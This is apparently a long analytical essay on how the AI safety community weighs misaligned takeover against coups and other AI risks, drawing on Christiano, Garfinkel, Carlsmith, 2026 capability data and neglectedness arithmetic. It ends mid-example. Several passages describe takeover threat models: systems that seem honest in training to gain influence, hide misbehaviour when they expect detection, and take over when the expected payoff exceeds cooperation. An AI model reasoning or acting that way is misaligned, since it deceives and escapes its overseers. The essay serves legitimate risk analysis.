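In one scenario, AI becomes very good at pursuing whatever people can measure. Reported crime is much easier to measure than actual crime, so a police force that used AI to bring down reported crime might end up hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. For a while people would notice such problems and choose better measures. As the system grew more complicated, they would need AI to do this too, and that AI would also be pursuing something measurable. Shareholders would still own companies and citizens would still have governments, but their decisions would matter less and less. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, and any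 country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

The other story starts with training, in which developers keep whatever scores well. A system that seeks influence will score well, because that is a good way to get influence. If developers favour systems that seem honest, they also favour systems that are good at seeming honest. These systems would behave well as long as doing so helped them gain influence. It would stop helping once society depended on AI so heavily that it could not recover from many systems failing together. Christiano thought the break would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. It could also come quietly, with military leaders discovering it when they give an order and nothing happens.

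He did not know how often training would produce systems like this. Developers improve AI step by step, so they might build a system that does roughly the right thing before any system is sophisticated enough to benefit from pretending to. Still, he found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared the result to handing the world's work to 100 billion employees who together are much more powerful than humanity. Humans could not take the work back, because they would have no alternative and almost everyone doing the work would not want them to.

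The weak point in both stories is that people would have years to notice and fix misaligned systems. Part of Christiano's answer was that fixing small failures well can hide the danger. If people catch them all early, they may never see a medium-sized failure that would frighten them into doing something expensive. Another answer is that owners will put up with a slightly misaligned system because it can be very useful.

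### Garfinkel's objections

Ben Garfinkel, also at the Future of Humanity Institute, found the classic arguments quite convincing when he first encountered them. By the time 80,000 Hours published its interview with him (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*), he objected to several of their steps.

Garfinkel doubted the "brain in a box" scenario, in which a single system suddenly matches people at everything in a world otherwise like ours. He expected AI to master more tasks each year, so the first system that could do everything a person can would arrive among many others that had long since surpassed people at most things. By then, people should have seen smaller versions of any serious safety problem. He compared this to climate change, which people have not solved despite decades of notice, but which would be much worse if the climate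 had changed overnight.

He also questioned the claim that human values are too complicated to give to a machine. Nobody can write down exact rules for recognising a face or flying a helicopter, but AI systems have learned both from data. He asked why they should not learn what people want in the same way.

Garfinkel's third objection was that even if most possible goals would lead an AI to seek power, it doesn't follow that the AI we build will probably seek power. If each of an aeroplane's 100 windows can be open or shut, all but one of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements have at least one window open, yet engineers always choose the one with every window shut. Garfinkel argued that to predict what people will build, we have to look at the process that produces it, not at the share of possible designs that have some feature.

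A fairly good answer to the point about faces and helicopters is that a capable AI could understand exactly what people want without wanting it too, and that understanding would help it pass their tests. The aeroplane objection is harder to dismiss. It makes the dispute an empirical one about whether training favours good goals or goals that only look good in training. Christiano's second story is an argument that we should not count on training to favour good goals.

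Some readers defended the old arguments as overextended rather than wrong. They held that intelligence and goals can vary independently, that power is useful for many goals, and that sufficiently capable AI will eventually bring very fast progress. In their view, the mistake was to treat these abstract claims as a full description of what would happen, and later writers added the missing premises, much as scientists fill in a young theory. Garfinkel largely agreed about the claims on goals and power, which he considered correct but nowhere near enough to establish a high level of risk. He did not accept this defence of the claim about speed, because Yudkowsky had predicted growth that was sudden, extreme and confined to one place. If growth turns out otherwise, that premise was mistaken and not just incomplete.

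Garfinkel was no more satisfied with the replacement arguments. He found some of them plausible, but many amounted to a couple of recent blog posts. He would not have felt comfortable asking for millions of dollars or large numbers of career changes on that basis. He still supported expanding the field, partly because so few people worked in it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, published a much more detailed version the following year. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

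| What happens by 2070 | Probability, given the rows above |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it won't seek power in unintended ways than to build AI that will, but that still looks attractive to use | 40% |
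| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%. If we assume that people can build the systems in the top row, the figure is about 8%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

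Carlsmith did not consider these numbers stable. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and using low or high values for every premise gave totals from 0.1% to 40%. Long chains of premises also tend to make the total too low, because people hesitate to call any single step nearly certain and because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the steps failed. As a check, he compressed the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The result was again about 5%, although he admitted that he was used to thinking in six steps by then.

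Carlsmith separated five things that people tend to group together as "takeoff". Progress may be *fast*, *discontinuous* (much faster than past trends would have predicted), or *concentrated* (leaving one actor with far more powerful AI than anyone else). There may also be an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI speeds up AI research and growth becomes explosive, or *recursive self-improvement*, in which a particular system repeatedly improves itself. These can occur separately. For example, AI could advance very quickly while staying on trend and while several companies remain about equally advanced. Carlsmith thought each of the five would affect the danger, but his argument didn't assume any of them.

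Like Garfinkel, Carlsmith thought gradual progress would probably produce some early failures, which he called warning shots, but he gave three reasons not to rely on them. First, recognising a problem doesn't solve it. Training an AI not to lie, for example, may only teach it to avoid lies that people can detect. Second, more capable systems would misbehave openly less often because they could better predict when they would get caught, so the problem might seem to go away. Third, some developers would press on regardless, for profit or to keep up with a rival. He also used climate change as an example, but drew a gloomier lesson from it. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but emissions are still a problem.

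The argument is weaker without a sudden jump, as the 40% in the fifth row shows. In Bostrom's account, humanity can no longer stop a misaligned AI once it has a decisive strategic advantage. Carlsmith thought that even after AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage, humanity would more likely than not stop them from taking over. Governments might ban whole classes of system after a bad enough scare, much as accidents led countries to cut back on nuclear power.

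His total covers misaligned AI that seeks power, but not cases where AI gives power to the wrong people. So even if every number in the table is right, the table doesn't show whether misaligned takeover deserves more attention than a coup.

Carlsmith later drew attention to another assumption in the classic arguments, that AI will be able to take over very easily and by many different routes. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at *S*, a failed attempt at *F* and the best outcome it can get by cooperating at *B*. If *p* is its chance of success, and it simply maximises expected value, it will try to take over when

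***pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *B***

Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to an AI (*S*) and a failed one is worth 0 (*F*). If the AI is 99% sure of success, it will attempt a takeover even if cooperation is worth 98 to it. If it is 60% sure, it will cooperate whenever cooperation is worth more than 60. Bostrom imagined an AI that is given the task of making at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has succeeded. That only makes sense if taking over involves almost no effort or risk for the AI.

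The number of routes to takeover matters for a similar reason. If there are hundreds, an AI with an imperfect aversion to lying will probably find one that doesn't count as lying by its own definition. But if every route requires deceiving people or hacking data centres, even crude training against deception and hacking might be enough to prevent takeover. These considerations are less reassuring for much more powerful systems, for which takeover might be easy. Carlsmith hoped, however, that people could first use weaker AI to improve alignment research and computer security.

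### Rationalisation or independent support

When people still hold a conclusion after the original argument for it has failed, they may have gone looking for new reasons because they wanted to keep it. The new reasons may also be good ones, and these two explanations predict different things.

If people were rationalising, the new arguments should have come mainly from those who had believed the old one, and takeover's share of the total risk should have stayed about the same however much confidence in a sudden jump declined. If the new arguments provide independent support, they should also convince people who never expected a jump. Takeover's share should then have fallen somewhat, because a jump was one route to takeover and gradual progress leaves more time for wars and coups. In the previous section's invented forecast, lowering the probability of a fast takeoff from 80% to Christiano's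 one third reduces takeover's share from 83% to about 63%. To keep the share at 83%, the forecaster would have to become more worried about takeover in the gradual case, and should be able to explain why.

No one seems to have measured the share before Clarke and colleagues did in 2020, so there is no earlier figure to compare with theirs. Most of their respondents had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario, yet the median respondent still attributed half of the risk to misalignment. The share may have fallen to 50% from something higher, or respondents may have moved probability from one kind of misalignment to another without changing the total.

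Estimates from individuals don't settle the question either. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an early interview, Christiano guessed that failure to align AI made the future about 10% worse in expectation, which he called "kind of a random number". In 2023 he gave takeover a 22% chance. The two figures measure different things, but nothing in them suggests that his worry was shrinking. Carlsmith's estimate at least doubled in about a year. But takeover's share of the total risk can fall even as its probability rises, if other risks rise faster. Takeover made up just under half of the total in Christiano's 2023 estimates, and someone defending its old dominance would probably have given it a larger share.

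The rationalisation reading also fits Christiano badly. In 2014 he was already sceptical that any single AI would get far ahead without very rapid change, so he did not develop his gradual scenarios to replace a belief he had just given up. The reading better fits anyone who joined the field after reading *Superintelligence*, gave up on the jump and then adopted the gradual scenarios without changing their estimates. Adamczewski could not tell from published arguments how many people did this. Some of the shift may have happened without anyone changing their mind, since some people already feared misuse in 2010 and the field may have let more of them in.

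Christiano said in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that you could remove almost any single factor he was about to discuss and some risk would remain. He added that each factor makes the situation a little worse, which implies that his estimate should fall a little each time one drops out. If it never fell, a sceptic would have some reason to suspect that no evidence could change his mind.

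The old and new arguments rest on the same claims about goals and power, so Garfinkel's aeroplane objection weakens both. Carlsmith also warned that he already worried about the subject, as did the people he discussed it with most. Even allowing for these problems, the new arguments, which allow for gradual progress, give someone who never believed in a sudden jump a reason to take takeover seriously, though they give much weaker support for treating everything else as secondary.

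### How fast AI is improving in 2026

Much of this debate took place before there was good data on how fast AI was improving. There is more data now, and Carlsmith's distinctions help to interpret it.

AI progress is fast. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, proposed a measure called the time horizon. It is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI system completes half of the time. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the rate at about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Growth had not slowed by November, when METR reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, still tenfold a year. By then the best public models could handle tasks of up to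 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

An increase from threefold to tenfold growth changes the trend, which is different from a sudden jump above it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates an acceleration to around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. One of its four measures showed no acceleration, possibly because that measure gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not been training for.

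The best candidate for a discontinuity is in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR used OpenAI's records to calculate that prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it had from 2022 through 2025. The usual relationship between computing power and error would have suggested a slowdown. The acceleration counts as discontinuous by Carlsmith's definition, since nobody extrapolating from earlier years would have predicted it. But the data come from one company's models predicting that company's own code, and a fall in prediction error does not translate simply into the ability to overpower anyone.

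Forecasters disagree about whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks it has. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), every author said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately and substantially slowed down. Their estimates of the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already accelerating research at one company.

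Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its overall progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed one unusually strong model to more computing power and investment. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its senior leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International.

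Both could be true if DeepMind is in the constant-rate case of Bostrom's equation, where progress looks steady but would stall without AI's contribution. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing gains that came after the October report, or speaking loosely. A measured rate of progress is better evidence about acceleration than an executive's account of its causes, so DeepMind's experience is still a reason to doubt that the feedback is explosive.

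### How much of the founding premise returns

The evidence on speed has moved towards Yudkowsky's view, though it is still far from supporting a takeoff within a week. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027 and explosive economic growth follows soon afterwards, world output will not have time to double over a full four years before that growth begins. By Christiano's definition, that would be a fast takeoff. The takeoff could still be slow if construction, regulation and the difficulty of reorganising companies delay the growth for several years.

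Fast progress brings back part of the worry about trial and error. Engineers can still learn from early failures, but they have months to do it, much less time than Garfinkel imagined. Fast progress also leaves less time between the first system that clumsily tries to deceive people and the first that deceives them well.

The founders' story left out rival humans because it assumed one AI would be far ahead of everyone else, and none of these measurements shows that. Faster progress does make any given lead matter more, as Carlsmith had warned. When time horizons double every seven months, a developer six months ahead has a horizon about 1.8 times its rival's. When they double every 3.6 months, the same lead makes it about 3.2 times as long. That is a serious commercial advantage, and perhaps a military one, but it is far smaller than the advantage of a winner who finishes before anyone else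 has started.

Rapid AI progress also raises risks other than misaligned takeover. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), another Forethought paper, starts from the possibility that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, and lists many dangers that could follow, including new weapons of mass destruction and autocracies that rely on AI. If a government has only two years to write rules for misaligned systems, it must also decide in that time who may command an obedient one. Faster progress is therefore a good reason to think takeover more likely. But to conclude that takeover also makes up a larger share of the total risk, one would need to show that haste damages alignment research more than it damages the checks on people in power.

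## How neglectedness gets mixed with probability

A person can reasonably work on misaligned takeover while believing that some other catastrophe is more likely, provided few other people are working on takeover. Effective altruists have a standard method for weighing this. According to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, gave it a quantitative form in late 2014. It has three factors:

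- *Importance* is how much good it would do to solve a given share of the problem.
- *Tractability* is how large a share of the problem a given percentage increase in effort would solve.
- *Neglectedness* is how large a percentage increase one more person represents. A recruit adds 10% to a field of ten people and 0.1% to a field of a thousand.

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* explains that multiplying scale, neglectedness and solvability gives how much good one more person would do, because the units in between cancel out.

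### The value of one more worker

For a catastrophe, importance is the probability that it happens times the harm it would do. Suppose *R* people already work on preventing it, and a 1% increase in their number would remove *t*% of the remaining risk. One more person increases the workforce by a fraction 1/*R*, and so removes a fraction *t*/*R* of the risk. This gives:

**value of one more worker = probability × stakes × tractability ÷ existing effort**

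So far this follows from the definitions. If we also assume that each doubling of effort removes the same amount of risk, the total risk removed grows with the logarithm of *R*. The slope of a logarithm is proportional to 1/*R*, so the thousandth worker removes about a hundredth as much risk as the tenth.

Suppose two dangers have the same stakes and tractability. The first has a 20% chance of happening and 1,000 people working on it, while the second has a 10% chance and 30 people. That is 0.02 percentage points of probability per worker for the first and 0.33 for the second, so one more person would do about 17 times as much good by working on the second. Someone might have seen takeover as the less likely but more neglected danger fifteen years ago, and might see power concentration that way today.

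This advantage shrinks as more people work on the less likely danger. Once 500 people work on it, a new recruit does as much good in one field as in the other. Someone who could assign all 1,030 workers would put only about a third of them on the less likely danger, in proportion to its probability. Neglect is a reason to move people towards that danger, but it doesn't justify keeping most of the world's effort there.

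The figure of 17 also depends on how quickly returns are assumed to diminish. If the value of one more worker were inversely proportional to the square root of existing effort, working on the less likely danger would be only about three times as valuable. If every worker achieved as much as the last, only probability would matter, and working on the less likely danger would be half as valuable.

Cotton-Barratt argued that logarithmic returns are a reasonable approximation for a field made up of many separate problems. Suppose the problems range in difficulty from a week's work to a century's, with similar numbers at each level, and hard ones are no more valuable than easy ones. People who start with the easiest will solve the problems that take about a week, then those that take about ten weeks, then those that take about a hundred. Each batch takes roughly ten times as much work as the one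 before and does about as much good.

He warned that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field, and his argument excludes fields where one discovery matters far more than the rest. Both exceptions are relevant here, because a field of 30 people is near its beginning and alignment might depend on one discovery. Readers of *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) gave examples of small fields where the approximation fails. Raising spending on a COVID vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could pay to reach billions of people. Another reader had looked into adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and found no organisation to fund. As an alternative, *Against neglectedness* describes using a field's own history to estimate how fast returns diminish, but a very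 new field has little history.

Differences in tractability could also outweigh a 17-fold advantage. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* uses as its baseline a problem where doubling the effort gives a 10% chance of a solution. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the effort, for the same 10% chance. Few solvable problems are harder than that, and few are ten times easier than the baseline, since one doubling would then solve them. Most problems therefore fall within a hundredfold range, which is wide enough to reverse the ranking in the example.

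### Neglect as a reason to expect a catastrophe

Neglect can legitimately raise the probability of a catastrophe, because a catastrophe is more likely when fewer people try to prevent it. For this reason, Christiano put the probability of takeover by AI systems that humans build at 15%, but at about 50% if nobody tried to avoid it. In the discussion of his estimates, he added that takeover would eventually be 80–90% likely if nobody made any effort to avoid it for the indefinite future and nothing else went wrong.

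Someone who shared Christiano's views about AI but expected the world to ignore the problem should therefore give a figure closer to 50% than to 15%. Another participant in the same discussion gave even more weight to society's response, putting the chance of disaster at 95% or more if its efforts fell short. Their overall estimate therefore changed almost entirely with their guess about whether governments and companies would act. The response to COVID had made them more pessimistic, and some reactions to public warnings about AI had made them slightly less so.

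*Stop talking about p(doom)* argues that people quote the probability of disaster as if it were a physical constant, when it could change a great deal depending on what humanity does. The same number can also mean different things, depending on how much safety work the forecaster expects. A forecaster who says 15% because she expects a large and effective safety effort might be more worried about the technical problem than someone who says 20% and expects no effort.

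Neglect therefore enters the formula twice, through probability and through existing effort. Both uses are legitimate, but the estimate of tractability must be consistent with them. Suppose two dangers would each have a 30% chance of happening if only one person worked on each, and every doubling of the workforce lowers that chance by two percentage points.

| | Crowded danger | Neglected danger |
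|---|---|---|
| Workers | 1,024 | 32 |
| Doublings so far | 10 | 5 |
| Remaining probability | 10% | 20% |
| Removed by the next doubling | 2 points, a fifth of the risk | 2 points, a tenth of the risk |

The next doubling of effort takes two percentage points off either risk, so one more person achieves 32 times as much on the neglected danger. Someone who noticed that this danger was also twice as likely, and assumed that a doubling would remove the same *fraction* of either risk, would get 64. They would be counting the lack of past effort twice, once in the factor of 32 and again in the danger's higher probability.

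An early critique of the framework described a less mathematical version of this mistake. A neglected cause scores well on neglectedness, but it may also score well on importance, because the problem is still serious when nobody has dealt with it, and on tractability, because nobody has tried the most promising approaches. Most of the case for the cause then comes from the fact that few people work on it.

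Neglect can also be evidence that a danger is small. If competent people examined it closely and decided it was not worth their time, a forecaster should lower her estimate. 80,000 Hours treats neglect as a good sign only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons. Its main example is that society cares too little about future generations. If that is why governments ignored misaligned AI, their neglect is only weak evidence about how likely takeover is.

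### Raising an estimate because others underrate the danger

Suppose a forecaster gives a danger a 10% probability, having already allowed for how little prevention she expects. She notices that hardly anyone takes it seriously, concludes that people badly underrate it, and starts saying 20%, though she has learned nothing new about AI or about what people will do to control it. She then uses the framework to decide where to work and divides the 20% by the 30 people in the field. In the earlier example, the higher probability raises the advantage from 17 times to 33 times.

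At first this error makes little difference to what she does, since she would have chosen the neglected danger anyway. It matters more as the field grows. Once each danger has 1,000 people working on it, her original estimate would favour the other danger by two to one, while her inflated estimate would show a tie. The danger she chose is no longer neglected by then, but she may still be saying 20%, and newcomers will have taken that number as a forecast. If many people had done this with misaligned takeover, the community's emphasis on it could have outlasted the neglect that first justified it.

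No one in the safety community appears to have admitted stating a higher probability for a danger because it was neglected. The closest statements are about what to work on.

Karnofsky's 2023 Cold Takes post *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)* explains why misaligned AI was his main focus. He considered it a significant risk, and likely unless people took specific steps to prevent it. He also saw significant hope of avoiding it, and thought the odds would improve as more people understood the danger. He thought people underrated it compared with the more easily grasped hope that people they like will build powerful AI first. He also had reservations about the usual ways of acting on that hope. Helping a particular company win requires judging whose leadership is good, and urging US policymakers to focus on AI might push other governments to start their own projects.

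Karnofsky listed the claim that the danger is underrated separately from the claim that it is significant, as the framework requires. A danger is underrated if it deserves more attention than it gets, and that judgment already depends on an estimate of how serious the danger is. Raising the estimate because the danger is underrated would be circular.

He also feared that people generally worried too much about power imbalances relative to misaligned AI. His explanation was about what attracts attention rather than about probability. He thought people get more excited about helping the good side win than about avoiding an outcome that is bad for everyone, and that they are too confident about which side is good. He added that the world was paying too little attention to a huge range of risks, so neglect alone could not have led him to choose misalignment.

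Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, judged importance and neglectedness separately when he discussed AI-enabled coups on episode 46 of AXRP in August 2025. He ranked coups "maybe second behind AI takeover" in importance, but considered them more important than takeover on the margin once he took neglectedness into account. He also ranked coups above terrorists' use of AI to make biological weapons, though he said he had not thought about that comparison in depth. He reasoned that very few people want everyone to die, whereas many want more power, and some of them will control advanced AI by default. He also found it easier to see how a coup's effects could last for a very long time.

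Davidson's ranking by importance combines probability with stakes, so it doesn't show how likely he thinks a coup is. But he adjusts for neglectedness separately, so a listener who disagrees about how neglected coups are can remove that adjustment and recover his original order, with takeover first. This would not be possible if the adjustment were already part of the probability.

In the February 2026 survey of safety leaders, one respondent wrote that all the listed issues deserved much more support, and that their answers therefore focused "primarily on which ones seem most neglected". This was sensible, because the question was about where extra resources should go, not about probabilities.

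In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, by contrast, Clarke and colleagues asked only about probabilities, not which interventions respondents favoured. The 50% share for misalignment in their results is therefore less likely to simply reflect the respondents' research priorities. Respondents could still have given a neglected danger a few extra points out of habit.

The lack of an admission is therefore weak evidence that the error is rare. A better test, which nobody seems to have tried, would be to ask forecasters how likely takeover is if a fixed number of people, say 1,000, work to prevent it, and to repeat the question as the field grows. The field's growth should not change their answers, because the question holds prevention constant. If forecasters were raising their estimates because the danger was neglected, those estimates would fall as the field grew. Forecasters would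 also change their answers as they learned more about AI, so the test would work best with a comparison danger whose field was not growing.

### Whose effort counts

Anyone who uses the formula has to decide who counts as already working on a problem. Suppose takeover has a 20% probability and 1,000 people working on it, while AI-enabled coups have a 10% probability and 30 people working on them. Judges, election monitors, investigative journalists and military lawyers also protect countries against coups, though few of them think about AI. Suppose there are 10,000 of them.

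| Who counts as working against AI-enabled coups | Equivalent workers | Better choice for one more person |
|---|---|---|
| Only the specialists | 30 | Coups, by about 17 times |
| Specialists, plus outsiders at 4.7% of a specialist each | 500 | Neither |
| Specialists, plus outsiders at full value | 10,030 | Takeover, by about 20 times |

The probabilities are the same in every row. People who agree about how likely each catastrophe is could therefore disagree by a factor of more than 300 about where a recruit would do the most good, just because they count different people.

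*ITN 201* (2025), a guide to common mistakes with the framework, warns against describing a problem broadly to estimate its importance and then counting only a narrow kind of work as existing effort. For example, someone might estimate the value of major institutions making wiser decisions, then count only the people who say they work on "improving institutional decision-making". The guide attributes this mistake partly to "methodology myopia" (counting only one kind of approach to a problem) and the "insider's curse" (not knowing about work outside one's own circle). A community of programmers probably knows most of the people who work on alignment but few of those who study how armies obey orders, so it is likely to exaggerate how neglected coups are.

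80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, meaning the work of people who are consciously trying to solve the problem. It then lowers its estimate of tractability if others are already making progress indirectly, because they will have tried many of the promising approaches. Counting everyone and adjusting for how useful their work is should give roughly the same answer. The answer will be wrong if the count leaves out indirect effort and the tractability estimate still assumes that all the easy work remains.

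The dispute then depends on how much outsiders' work reduces this particular danger. Davidson's account of coups gives a reason to think the effect is small. Someone who tries to seize power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and their refusal is a large part of what protects a democracy. If AI systems can replace them, experience with keeping human soldiers loyal to a constitution may be of little help. But Davidson also thinks that courts, legislatures and other institutions that check power could agree that military AI must follow the law and answer to more than one person. If people in those institutions would do this without prompting from the safety community, their work should count for more.

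Some of the people whose work helps prevent takeover also go uncounted. AI companies want systems that follow instructions, because customers will not pay for systems that don't. In 2023 Christiano was somewhat optimistic that takeover might not happen even without any policy intervention, because companies might solve the problem while making a good product, with modest concern from their staff and leaders. If so, much of the engineering at AI companies helps prevent takeover, and including it makes takeover look less neglected.

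Forecasters should also consider future efforts to reduce a risk. A respondent to the February 2026 survey expected national security agencies to deal with AI-enabled bioterrorism in the near term, and so thought the community should spend less on it. The respondent also thought the danger of an authoritarian state was more likely to come from those agencies. If so, a larger national security budget would make bioterrorism less neglected but might make an authoritarian state more likely.

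The value of one more worker on a problem depends on everyone's useful effort, including effort from outside the safety community. The community's own headcount matters for deciding how to divide its members among problems, given what everyone else does. 80,000 Hours recommends that members of a large group spread out over several problems, but a group that is small compared with the rest of the world may do best to concentrate. Suppose 1,000 outsiders work on a danger with a 20% probability, nobody works on one with a 10% probability, and a community has 300 members. All 300 should work on the less likely danger, since it remains the better choice until 500 people work on it. Someone who saw only the community might conclude that its members considered this the most likely catastrophe, or even the only one.

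This may describe the early safety community well. If so, its members should have started moving to other problems as outsiders took up alignment, unless they also thought takeover was the most likely catastrophe or the easiest to prevent.

### The charge that public figures were too low

Some people have accused the community of the opposite distortion, publishing probabilities that are too low. In a 2021 discussion of Carlsmith's report, one commenter argued that effective altruists had a record of understating both the risk from AI and the chance that AI would have large effects soon. The commenter cited a 2016 post in which Karnofsky gave at least a 10% chance that AI would transform the world within 20 years. Because he gave a minimum and no best guess, readers were likely to remember the lowest number he considered reasonable. The commenter also cited 80,000 Hours' 2017 estimate of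 a 1–10% chance that AI would cause a severe catastrophe, perhaps an existential one, within a century. Based on private correspondence, the commenter believed that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would have put the risk of existential catastrophe from unsolved technical problems above 10%.

Others disputed that figure. One participant doubted that it was true even in 2017 and offered to bet that it wasn't true in 2021. Carlsmith replied that the figure conflicted with what he had heard from researchers outside the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He agreed that social pressure to avoid sounding alarmist could lead people to give low numbers, but he also saw a risk that people might give high numbers to be cautious. He wanted to keep the question of what to focus on separate from what he actually believed.

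The commenter could see why someone might publish only a minimum probability, which is easier to defend and may be enough to justify the action in question. This is more tempting when a danger is neglected. If almost nobody works on it, even a 1% chance may justify hiring more people, so an advocate has little reason to argue about whether the true figure is 30%. Relying on neglectedness can therefore lead people to state lower probabilities as well as higher ones.

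Another participant suggested that people who gave estimates of around 3% might gain credibility from sounding moderate, while those who gave around 30% had often chosen to work on AI safety because they were already very worried. Surveys can also push estimates upwards. The estimates in *Existential risk from AI survey results* were higher than those from somewhat similar groups. Readers discussed whether a recent forum debate had influenced the respondents, or whether some wanted to please the survey writer, who was known to consider the risk high.

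If people understated every kind of AI risk by the same proportion, takeover's share of the total would not change. If they mainly understated misaligned takeover, because it sounded the strangest, they privately gave it a larger share than their published figures implied, and their choice of work matched their beliefs more closely than those figures suggest. We can't tell which happened from the two public numbers the commenter criticised, because neither divided the risk among causes.

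## Who joins the field and what they are trained to do

People may choose to work on misaligned takeover because it suits their skills. By one count, AI safety organisations in September 2025 had the equivalent of about 600 full-time technical workers and about 500 people in policy, governance, advocacy and other non-technical roles. The same author estimated 300 and 100 for 2022, so the technical share of the field fell from three quarters to just over half.

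These numbers are rough. Readers objected that the count missed a lot of academic and Chinese research. The count also included 25 people at one Cambridge centre, although a staff member there guessed that only about a quarter of the centre's work concerned the governance of very powerful AI.

Both groups work on more than one danger. Technical researchers also study jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) and computer security, both of which are relevant to human misuse. Some of the advocacy groups in the non-technical count, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are mainly worried about takeover. Only one technical organisation, a two-person group that studies "lock-in", had a label that suggested a concern with permanent human rule.

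### What one fellowship looks for

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. Its *Summer 2026* page describes its largest programme so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors or research groups, including Anthropic's Alignment Science team and Redwood Research. MATS has 527 alumni and says that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. Because the field is small, MATS's admissions decisions affect who works in it.

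The figures below come from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an analysis of the summer 2026 intake. Applicants could express interest in several tracks, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

| Track of interest | Applicants | Share of all 2,203 applicants | Applicants who got an offer | Share of all 126 offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical (experiments on AI systems) | 1,683 | 76% | 107 | 85% |
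| Theory | 687 | 31% | 36 | 29% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 20% | 17 | 13% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 17% | 20 | 16% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 13% | 6 | 5% |

Most of the imbalance was already present in the MATS applicant pool. Nearly four times as many applicants were interested in empirical work as in policy and strategy, so MATS would have had a mostly technical cohort even if it had chosen applicants at random. Its selection process raised the ratio to about six to one.

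*Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes the formula MATS used to screen applicants for its empirical track. Research skills counted for 50%, technical execution for 35% and soft skills for 15%. Technical execution was half machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. MATS also cut the research score by 15% if an applicant's experience was adjacent to the projects they applied for, and by 40% if it was distant. For a historian of military coups with a research score of 80 out of 100, the 40% cut would lower that score to 48 and the overall score by 16 points. This is a sensible way to choose people to run experiments on neural networks, but it will not bring many experts on coups into the field.

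Most MATS applicants are early in their careers. *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows that in the cohort before summer 2026, 35% of applicants were at bachelor's level, 36% at master's level and 28% at doctoral level. Many are still learning the skills they will use, some of which the fellowship teaches. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 32 of the 123 respondents credited it with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CVs and 24 with giving them professional connections. Alumni who were doing well were more likely to answer, so these numbers probably overstate the programme's benefits.

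People's skills can only partly explain the field's emphasis on misaligned takeover, because some people acquired those skills as a result of it. A forty-year-old programmer who takes up alignment is using what she already knows. But a new graduate might learn to run experiments on language models because safety organisations hire people who can, and skills learned for that reason cannot be the original cause of the emphasis.

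MATS has been broadening the subjects it covers. After its winter 2023–24 programme, it planned to rely less on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network) and to support mentors in AI governance, but also to screen more applicants for software engineering skills. By autumn 2026 it offered tracks in policy and governance and in strategy and forecasting, and had added one on catastrophic biological risk from AI. A newcomer worried mainly about misuse therefore now has an obvious place to apply.

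### Why programmers should often work on alignment anyway

Suppose Ana is a programmer and Ben is a constitutional lawyer. In a year, each could complete this many projects by working on only one problem:

| | Alignment projects | Power-concentration projects |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 3 |
| Ben | 1 | 2 |

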